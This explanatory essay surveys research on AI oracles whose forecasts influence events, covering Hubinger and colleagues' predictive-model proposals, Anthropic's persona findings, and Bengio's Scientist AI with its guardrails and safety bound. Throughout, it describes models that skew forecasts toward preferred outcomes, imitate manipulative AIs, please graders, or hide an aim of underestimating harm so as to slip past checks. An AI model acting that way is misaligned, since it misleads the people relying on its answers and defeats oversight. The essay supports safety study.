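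The promise makes ignoring the answer normal, but the number still causes problems. Users can show the model only an observation that the number came up. If the draw was very unlikely, the model may find it more probable that somebody tampered with the generator. People in the predicted world might also react strangely to such a coincidence, perhaps by concluding that they live in a simulation. Other AI systems might publish guesses about what the ignored model would have answered, which would restore its influence. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should contain no powerful AI at all.

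They also suggest asking only about the past. Nothing a model prints today can change what happened before it existed, so even a score-maximizing predictor has no reason to distort its answer. Users could ask about the period between the end of the training data and the model's construction, but this period is short. Users could also ask about a past that differs from the real one, such as a 2020 with a nuclear war. A model trained on text from 2022 would know that this war never happened. It might treat the request as fiction, or as evidence that somebody had manipulated the records.

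The model would also know that somebody eventually built it. It might therefore make every history it predicts lead to its own creation, and so end up predicting itself after all. A model that took its own answers as evidence about the answers of similar models could have the same problem in a past where those models existed but it did not.

The third option is a consequence-blind model, which never considers the effect of its answer, whatever the question. It is hard to specify which effects the model should ignore. An answer can affect its own accuracy through the people who read it and through other AI systems that anticipate it. It can also change which questions people ask next. One proposal is to train the model to follow causal decision theory, so that, like a causal oracle, it considers only what its answer causes. A stricter version would also ignore the answer's direct effect on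 what others do. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to control which decision theory a model learns, and they aren't sure that a predictor would have one.

### Predicting a dangerous AI

Even if developers succeeded in building a model that was myopic, honest and blind to its own influence, it could still output dangerous text. If users ask for a text that an AI probably wrote, the model predicts what that AI would write. If that AI wanted to manipulate people, the model would imitate, as well as it could, the manipulative text that AI would write.

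The risk grows as AI improves. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. Similarly, a request for an unusually good piece of research could eventually imply an AI author. In a harmless example from 2023, GPT-3.5 was asked to continue an article about the future of AI and ended it with a line saying that an AI writer had written it. This example is only suggestive, because OpenAI had trained the model further after it learned to predict text, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

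The danger is greater when people are less likely to produce the requested research themselves. Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to a hostile and very capable AI already existing in secret, and assumes that this AI would fake whatever users ask to see. If people had a 10% chance of producing the research, the model would put the probability that the hostile AI was behind it at about 9%. If people had a 1% chance, that probability would be about 50%, and if they had a one in ten thousand chance, it would be 99%. The chance of people fully solving the alignment problem within a year might well be that low.

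Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking about worlds where AI progress has stopped, perhaps because of a disaster that destroyed computer chip factories or a nuclear war that some researchers survived. This makes it less likely that somebody builds a dangerous AI later, but it doesn't reduce the chance that one exists already. It also makes the requested scenario less probable. If the war has a 2% chance and the survivors have a 10% chance of producing the research, the combined chance is 0.2%, and the probability that the hostile AI produced the research rises from 9% to about 83%. The precaution therefore helps only if the risk from later AI is greater than the risk it adds. These figures assume that the hostile AI knows what users will ask for and can fake it perfectly, which Hubinger and colleagues admit is not fully true.

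Users could also divide a large problem into many modest requests, each of which people might plausibly fulfil. If each request independently had a 0.5% chance of producing a hostile AI's text, 200 requests would produce one such text on average. But the risks may not be independent. If the model gives the existence of hostile AI a probability of 0 or 1, and only the users are unsure which, then either all the answers are safe or none are, and asking more questions adds no risk. Either way, users can't safely start one request from the answers to the last, because a year of research is even less likely to appear overnight than over a year.

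These methods stop working at some level of ability, because if a request is for something that no group of people could ever achieve, the model will almost certainly predict that an AI produced it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore offer conditioning as a way to use models up to the limit of what people could do, not as a solution for AI in general. They also see a circularity in using it without precautions, since asking a model about the future is then safe only if dangerous AI was unlikely to exist in that future anyway.

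This objection to oracles doesn't depend on premise 3 or on the AI having a goal of accuracy. It does require an answer long enough to contain something harmful. A forecast of the chance of a petrol shortage leaves an imitated AI very little room for harmful content, while a research paper leaves a great deal. The imitation must also be good enough to do damage. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher trying to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and nobody should trust that researcher's advice. This is a good reason to distrust the text, but weaker evidence that the text would be catastrophic, since a model of about human ability could only guess what a far more capable AI would say. A commenter on *The case for predictive models*, a 2024 follow-up by Hudson, still considered a pure predictor imitating a deceptive AI to be a huge problem.

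"Self-fulfilling misalignment" is the worry that training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes the model behave badly. Despite the similar name, this is separate from the problem of self-fulfilling predictions, which come true because people react to the model's answer. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), described the worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, and Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling it still "pretty hypothetical". The best experiment is in *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Given two possible actions in invented scenarios, a model trained on ordinary text chose the bad one 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding stories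 of AI behaving badly, about 1% of the data, raised it to 51%, while adding stories of AI behaving well lowered it to 9%. The good stories also helped on scenarios they did not cover, but the bad ones had no effect there. After identical further training, and with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%. The model trained on the extra bad stories then did better than the ordinary one, so the evidence that bad examples harm is much weaker than the evidence that good examples help.

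### What further training leaves of the predictor

After training a language model to predict text, developers now train it further to make it an assistant, and since 2025 this further training has included much more reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues' account applies if the assistant is still a predictive model, but if it has become an agent, wording requests carefully doesn't guarantee how it will behave.

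The optimistic view, named the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" in 2023, is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly, works like a long prompt. The model keeps predicting, but under an added assumption, such as that it is recording the words of a helpful assistant.

There is a mathematical case for this when training also penalizes the model for drifting away from its original predictions. If r(x) is the reward for a text x and β is the strength of the penalty, then the best possible result of training gives x a probability proportional to

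original probability of x × e^(r(x)/β).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward as evidence. Suppose one kind of answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the original model gave that kind 1% of the time. Its share of answers rises to about 3% with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.2, and 99.6% with β = 0.1. A text that had zero probability under the original model still has zero probability, however large its reward.

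Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways real training could fall short of this ideal. Training might keep only the planning machinery that the model had used to predict a helpful agent. Or the right kind of helpful agent might be so complicated to describe fully that training more easily finds an agent that has a simple goal of its own and works out what earns reward. Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine which assumption the model adopts, because "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same reward.

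Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They count deployment among the largest difficulties, because anyone with access to a powerful predictive model could ask it something reckless. Leading developers would have to be careful and fast, though Hubinger and colleagues are optimistic about finding a safe way to do this. In *The case for predictive models*, Hudson questions whether training would give a language model a deeper understanding of the world at all. Accurate predictions minimize the training loss, but the model might lower its loss with a powerful collection of rules of thumb instead.

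Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) review newer evidence from Anthropic and elsewhere in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that further training mostly refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of the evidence fits the predictive picture well. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the request as part of a computer file, much as a model trained only on prediction might. Researchers comparing models before and after further training have also found mostly the same internal features, with under 1% new in one study.

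But Marks and colleagues think that further training does more than tell a predictor what to assume. In their most relevant test, a model continues a message in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the user will set a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes. If it lands tails, the user will set one that it dislikes, such as helping to poison a city's water. The model's next word was "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the liked outcome held across 50 versions of the test, including ones where tails led to the liked task. Before the further training, when Anthropic had trained it only on prediction, the model usually gave each side about 50%.

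This departs from pure prediction, because a preference about the outcome changed the forecast, but neither of the original objections describes it. If we ignore continuations other than heads and tails, the model put the chance of heads at about 99%. For a fair coin, that has an expected Brier loss of about 0.49, against 0.25 for saying 50%, so an agent pursuing accuracy would not have given that answer. The test also doesn't show an attempt to influence the coin. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text that the model produces. The result is still troubling for somebody who wants an unbiased forecast, because the bias favours what the model's character would like to happen.

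They also describe how steering could arise even if every simulated character is honest. Suppose developers reward a model for holding users' attention. The model might learn a simple mechanism that switches characters whenever a user seems bored. No character would have the goal of holding attention, but the mechanism would select characters for that effect. An oracle could steer in a similar way if it learned to switch between honest forecasters with different views, depending on how readers would respond.

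More reinforcement learning could make the predictive picture less accurate. Reinforcement learning has taught neural networks that start with no training text to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so it can create goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on. Evidence about language models is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study where models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes through further training, and another where small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expect larger amounts of reinforcement learning to leave more room for agency outside the characters. Their impression is that the predictive picture did not become less useful during 2025, but they offer no measurement.

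The experiments on reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 are the strongest evidence of change, since later versions from the same reinforcement learning run sided more with what they thought their grader would reward. The experiments also relied on the models acting on what they had read about their grader, which the predictive picture explains well. A defender of the picture could therefore say that reinforcement learning had selected a character who is eager to please graders. For an oracle, that distinction would make little practical difference, because a predicted character who cares how its forecasts will score, and knows that people will act on them, has the same reason to skew them as an agent would.

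## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

Language models predict characters who want things because developers train them to continue text, and people's writing is full of such characters. The Scientist AI programme would train a predictor on much the same text without training it to write. The predictor would take a statement and return the probability that it is true. Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave it a mathematical form. Their plan is the most developed reply to the objections so far.

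Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in the outcomes of its answers. The idea depends on the difference between predicting agents and being one. A historian can explain a general's plan in detail without wanting the general to win. A predictor could likewise model a con artist's next move, or forecast how its own published answer will affect a bank, and treat both as facts about the world. It would become an agent only if it chose its answers to bring about a particular outcome.

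The design allows for premise 1 of the influence argument, that people act on the answers. It makes premise 2 false during training, because developers never grade the predictor on outcomes that its own answers affected. This is meant to stop the predictor from picking answers for their effect on its score, which is premise 3. If an honest answer might still do harm, separate software can withhold it. The design also works against the accuracy-as-goal argument, because the predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next and training never rewards an answer for making later questions easier.

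### Claims recorded as claims

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a company that states on a certain date that its product is safe. The training data would record that the company said this, which is true whether or not the product is safe. The predictor has to estimate the probability of a separate statement, that the product is safe. Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proved statements enter the data as facts.

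Suppose half of all such products are safe. Companies with a safe product always say so, and so do 80% of companies with an unsafe one. The company's statement then raises the probability that its product is safe from 50% to only about 56%. A model trained to continue the company's press release would still write that the product is safe.

The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior given all the data. Calculating the posterior starts from a prior, which gives some probability to every possible causal account of the world and more to shorter ones. Accounts that explain the data well gain probability, and the others lose it. The prior and the data then determine the answer to every question, so preferences about what an answer will cause do not affect it. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor. The training loss measures how far the predictor's answers are from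 the posterior and is zero only when they all match it.

On many subjects, such as psychology and history, the data contain claims but hardly any verified facts. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained how the predictor would learn to answer factual questions on such subjects. To explain why somebody said that the Earth is flat, the system must include "the Earth is flat" among the possible explanations and give it a probability. It should eventually give a higher probability to another explanation, such as that the speaker belongs to a group of people who share a false belief.

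Bengio and colleagues assume, without proof, that a network trained this way will treat a factual question as being about the world rather than about what people say. They suggest testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 plan, objects that training on human text brings back the malicious characters in that text. The proposed answer is to label the text as claims, but nobody has yet shown that labels are enough.

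### What training may not reward

The central rule is consequence-invariant training. Nothing in the training objective, the network updates or the choice between saved versions may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for what its deployed answers bring about. The rule covers consequences that have happened and ones that developers predict or want, and it forbids rewarding good outcomes as well as penalising bad ones.

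Reinforcement learning on real-world results clearly breaks the rule. Choosing between checkpoints, the versions that developers save during training, can also break it, though less obviously. Suppose one checkpoint forecasts a 0% chance of a petrol shortage every weekend and another forecasts 40%. If the developers publish each one's forecasts for a year and compare the errors, the 0% checkpoint wins because its forecasts influence drivers. The rule only allows them to compare the two on past weekends when no paper printed a forecast. The chance of a shortage on those weekends was 30%, so the 0% checkpoint loses, with an average Brier loss of 0.30 against 0.22.

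Developers may still train the predictor to forecast consequences, including the harm its own answers might do. They grade those forecasts only on how close they are to the posterior, not on what the answers later cause.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule as a symmetry. If the past and the prior give no reason to tell two futures apart, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. In one of their examples, a number rises or falls by one at each step, and the published forecast of a rise becomes the true chance of a rise as long as it is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the number to 10, for example, by forecasting a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

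A symmetric predictor can't do this. Up and down are mirror images here, so if it forecasts 75% when the number is 5, it has to forecast 25% when the number is −5, and that pushes the number away from 10. But it could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. In general, the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse this. They also accept that it would be hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training had the symmetry.

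### From the prediction to the published answer

A predictor that learned only from evidence could treat its own published answer as evidence about the world. If the newspaper prints a 40% chance of a shortage, a reader might infer that the paper had heard about a supply problem. The predictor should count only the effects of printing the forecast, so Scientist AI treats a published answer as an intervention, a value that somebody sets from outside.

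In the petrol town, the predictor would answer a separate question for each number the newspaper could print, and one for printing nothing. Each question has one right answer given the data and the prior, so the training target is unique even when several forecasts would come true if printed. The predictor estimates how the town would respond in each case, but doesn't choose which forecast to print.

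Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, makes that choice. It looks for a number that will still be the predictor's estimate after publication, which here is 40%. If several numbers qualify, it has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. If none does, it can publish the number that comes closest. In the city that raises its flood barrier at a forecast of 50%, that number is 50%, which is 40 points too high.

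The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing. (The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) Suppose the harm is a petrol shortage, and printing a forecast of 40% raises its probability from 30% to 40%. Its log-odds then rise by about 0.44, so the guardrail would withhold the forecast if its threshold were 0.4 but release it if the threshold were 0.5.

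The scaffold selects answers for their effects, but people wrote its criteria and can read them. Someone still has to define what counts as harm. The guardrail also relies on silence being the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training will never match the posterior exactly, and some imperfect predictors might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The ideal posterior, and not the imperfect predictor, supplies the probabilities for this test. Their main theorem is

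probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined by sorting predictors into narrow bands of training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

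The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the original share, which is itself at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the result. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the posterior has the symmetry they want. They argue but do not prove that C_bad and R_shell are both small, and the theorem is useful in practice only if they are.

They argue that C_bad is small because the training signal contains no information about what a predictor will cause. So training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if danger happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as the size of the gradients.

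Their case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. To let the harm through, the predictor must wrongly approve the chatbot's reply all 10,000 times. If each error would be made by 1% of the predictors in a band, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 10^−20,000. Bengio likewise argued in a talk (*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*) that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

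However, one network's errors are unlikely to be independent. A predictor that failed to predict how flattery harms vulnerable people might approve all 10,000 replies for that single reason. If 1% of predictors had this flaw, R_shell would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the two calculations differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, and the theorem doesn't establish which is closer to the truth.

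R_shell would also be hard to measure. A random network almost never predicts well, so drawing networks at random will not produce any in the low-loss bands. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors in the bands where training ends up. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

The safety case also has to assume that the ideal posterior would be safe behind its guardrail. A limit on each answer doesn't guarantee this, because small effects can add up. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1, too little to trigger the guardrail, a 1% risk becomes a 60% risk. Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on the simpler result that a predictor trained for long enough approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is. That result gives no protection while training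 is incomplete.

The argument covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own aims. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or agents built on top of the predictor. It also leaves out cases where several predictors influence one another, like the two newspapers whose forecasts each changed the events the other was predicting.

Much of the system doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting text into claims must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, May 2026) reported that LawZero planned to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary ones of the same size. It also planned to adapt existing open models, which would be quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantees. LawZero had raised about $35 million,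 and a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions.

### A hidden aim inside the network

Even without rewards for consequences, training might produce a network that has its own aim and predicts well only as long as doing so serves that aim. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to consistently underestimate harm when the guardrail queries it. Training includes similar questions, so these errors would raise the network's loss.

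Bengio and colleagues also rely on a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that could explain an answer. The predictor gives each statement a probability, which feeds into the final forecast. An explanation that only looked plausible would tend to clash with the predictor's other probabilities, and the loss penalises such clashes. They accept that a network could encode beliefs that it never expresses in words.

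The objection is strongest when the aim is implemented by a single mechanism. A network that contained the rule "underestimate harm whenever this helps the plan" would make thousands of coordinated errors from one cause. If the rule became active only in situations unlike the training questions, it would barely increase the training loss. Such networks may still be rare, and training that doesn't reward them has a real advantage over reinforcement learning. But counting errors can't show that they are rare. The risk depends on how often such a mechanism appears in networks that predict well, which nobody knows yet.

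### Feedback between one training run and the next

After deployment, the predictor's answers will help cause some outcomes. Developers may add records of these outcomes to the data for a later training run, but not to the data for the current one. The current predictor therefore gains nothing by influencing them.

This doesn't by itself prevent drift like the bank's, where repeated retraining raised the default rate from 10% to 25%. The new records would also have to include which forecast the bank used and what interest it charged. The next predictor could then learn that high forecasts cause defaults, and estimate what would happen under a lower one. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations where a forecast changes the outcome, and adding the results to the data. This should help the predictor separate a forecast's effect from other influences on the outcome,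 provided that real institutions record their forecasts as carefully.

Selection by people is harder to exclude. The rule covers how developers pick a checkpoint within a training run, but customers will prefer whichever company's oracle has the best record, and companies will copy what worked. An oracle whose published forecasts made events more predictable could win this competition even if every developer followed the rule.

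Choosing one predictor from several training runs can increase the risk only by a limited amount. If each of ten independent runs has probability p of producing a dangerous predictor, the chosen one is dangerous with probability at most 10p. The risk grows if each generation starts from copies of the last winner, as in the population-based training that made simple learners exploit their influence. Six rounds of choosing among ten could multiply the risk by up to a million. Starting every run from a new random network would prevent most of this build-up, although developers would still reuse the settings that had seemed to work.

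### When somebody acts on the answers

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised the criticism that an oracle is too easy to turn into an agent. A program could use the oracle to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve some goal, then carry out the action most likely to succeed. Bengio agreed that this works and said he plans to do it, with the oracle also estimating whether each action is safe. He said he had talked too much about non-agentic oracles when people want agents.

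Such a system is an agent even if its predictor has no aims. If drivers began to ignore high forecasts of a petrol shortage, an agent that wanted petrol stations to run dry would change its forecast to cause a shortage some other way. A disinterested predictor might also change its forecast, but only because the chance of a shortage had changed.

A system that uses the predictor to search for actions that score well will also find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one harmful action in a million as safe and very effective. A program that compares ten million actions will find about ten of these and rank them near the top. Bengio proposes having the predictor report a confidence level for each estimate, so that the system can reject questions it can't answer reliably. He would also train the acting part and the checking part together, so that neither learns to fool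 the other. The 2026 proofs don't cover such agents.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also points out that an oracle asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an AI agent to do it, and people might follow them. This is less of a problem for a predictor that only assigns probabilities to statements, because someone else has to propose the steps. But if the predictor honestly reported that building such an agent would probably work, someone might build it. The guardrail could withhold that answer if its definition of harm covered the case.

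The same post argues that a system which never acts can't learn what causes what, because the same correlations fit many causal stories. This seems too strong, since the records of a medical trial that assigned treatments at random contain evidence about causes even if the system didn't run the trial. A commenter added that causes usually come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they describe causes. Still, a predictor that can't run its own experiments may learn about causes more slowly than one that can.

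Another critique concerns the plan to use Scientist AI as a filter for other AI systems. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves limits on filtering and concludes that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent. If the Scientist AI were as capable as the agent, there would be no clear reason to use the untrusted agent. This is a serious problem for the near-term plan, but it doesn't suggest that the predictor would try to influence events. Lu and Bengio treat the predictor as one safeguard alongside limits on permissions, independent checks and human approval.

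### Taking away the choice of answer

When several answers are self-consistent, self-consistency alone doesn't determine which one the predictor gives. Much like the counterfactual oracle, the 2025 plan tried to avoid this problem by asking about a world where the answer has no influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that if the assumption of no influence contradicts the training data, the rules of probability don't determine an answer, and any number could look valid.

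Heitzig's objection to baseline answers also applies here. They describe a world where the oracle gives no answer, which is the wrong world for anyone who reads them. In his example, the founder's company has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. If the oracle answers 40%, she and her investors react, and the chance falls to about 31%.

The self-consistent answers are 10%, 80% and 90%. Any rule that the oracle itself uses to pick one gives it influence over the founder's future, and a capable system could learn to use that influence to bring about outcomes it prefers, such as a world that is easier to predict. The choice might affect only one company, but an oracle that thousands of founders consulted could favour whole industries without ever giving an inaccurate answer.

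Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The simplest requirement is that the probability resulting from the announcement falls within the set, but this is too weak. A set containing only 10% and a set containing only 90% both pass, so the oracle still has the same choice as before. The full range from 0% to 100% always passes but is useless. The requirement also ignores what would happen if readers settled on one part of the set and acted on that, as they may.

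He therefore requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of it, including no part at all. If f(C′) is the probability of success after readers adopt the set C′, an acceptable answer C satisfies

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

Enlarging C never removes anything from the right-hand side, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem the equation has a smallest solution, called the least fixed point. The oracle would always report that set, so it would have no choice between solutions.

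### The founder's two possible answers

In Heitzig's model, the founder responds to the midpoint of a set's range, but uncertainty unsettles her, so a wider range moves the result further towards the 40% baseline.

The calculation starts with no answer, which gives a chance of 40%. If readers adopt 40%, the chance becomes 31%, so 31% joins the set. Adopting 31% alone gives about 23%, and adopting 31% and 40% together gives about 27%, so both join the set too. Repeating this adds every value from 10% to about 26%, and scattered points above that up to 40%.

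This set is awkward to report. It also includes the self-consistent answer of 10% but leaves out 80% and 90%. In this example 80% is a tipping point, and the baseline is below it, so the calculation moves down to 10% and never reaches the higher answers. Although the oracle exercises no discretion, announcing this set gives the company about a 22% chance of success by Heitzig's formula, compared with 40% if the founder had never asked.

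The other proposal starts the calculation from the baseline and all three self-consistent answers, which gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. This treats the three answers alike, but the founder learns very little from the range. Her chance of success after reading it is about 41%, almost the same as if she had not asked.

Heitzig also considers allowing only unbroken ranges. If people react more strongly to higher forecasts, and a range never provokes a reaction outside those its individual numbers would provoke, the result is the range from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that somebody would reach by starting at the baseline and asking repeatedly. In the petrol town this gives "30% to 40%", which is short and useful. It is also much easier to compute. With unrestricted sets, the number of possibilities to check can grow from 1 to 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 in the first few rounds.

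All of these rules remove the oracle's discretion, but people still have to choose a rule, and they won't always want a neutral one. In the example of the two governments that mobilise if the forecast chance of war is 50% or higher, forecasts of 5% and 60% would both come true. If the governments would also mobilise without a forecast, Heitzig's smallest set contains only 60%, and publishing that forecast wouldn't stop them from mobilising. The scaffold that Bengio and colleagues describe could publish 5% instead, because it may prefer the self-consistent answer with less predicted harm. This is steering, but by a criterion that people chose and can inspect, and here it would reduce the chance of war from 60% to 5%.

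Heitzig presents his construction as a possible rule for that scaffold, and he leaves open how the oracle should estimate reactions to answers it never gives. The calculation depends on many such estimates, but outcomes test only the answer the oracle publishes. If the predictor was wrong about how the founder would react to 31%, its published set could be wrong too, and no later outcome would show which estimate was wrong. A predictor with a hidden aim could use those untested estimates to influence the answer, even though the rule for combining them is fixed.
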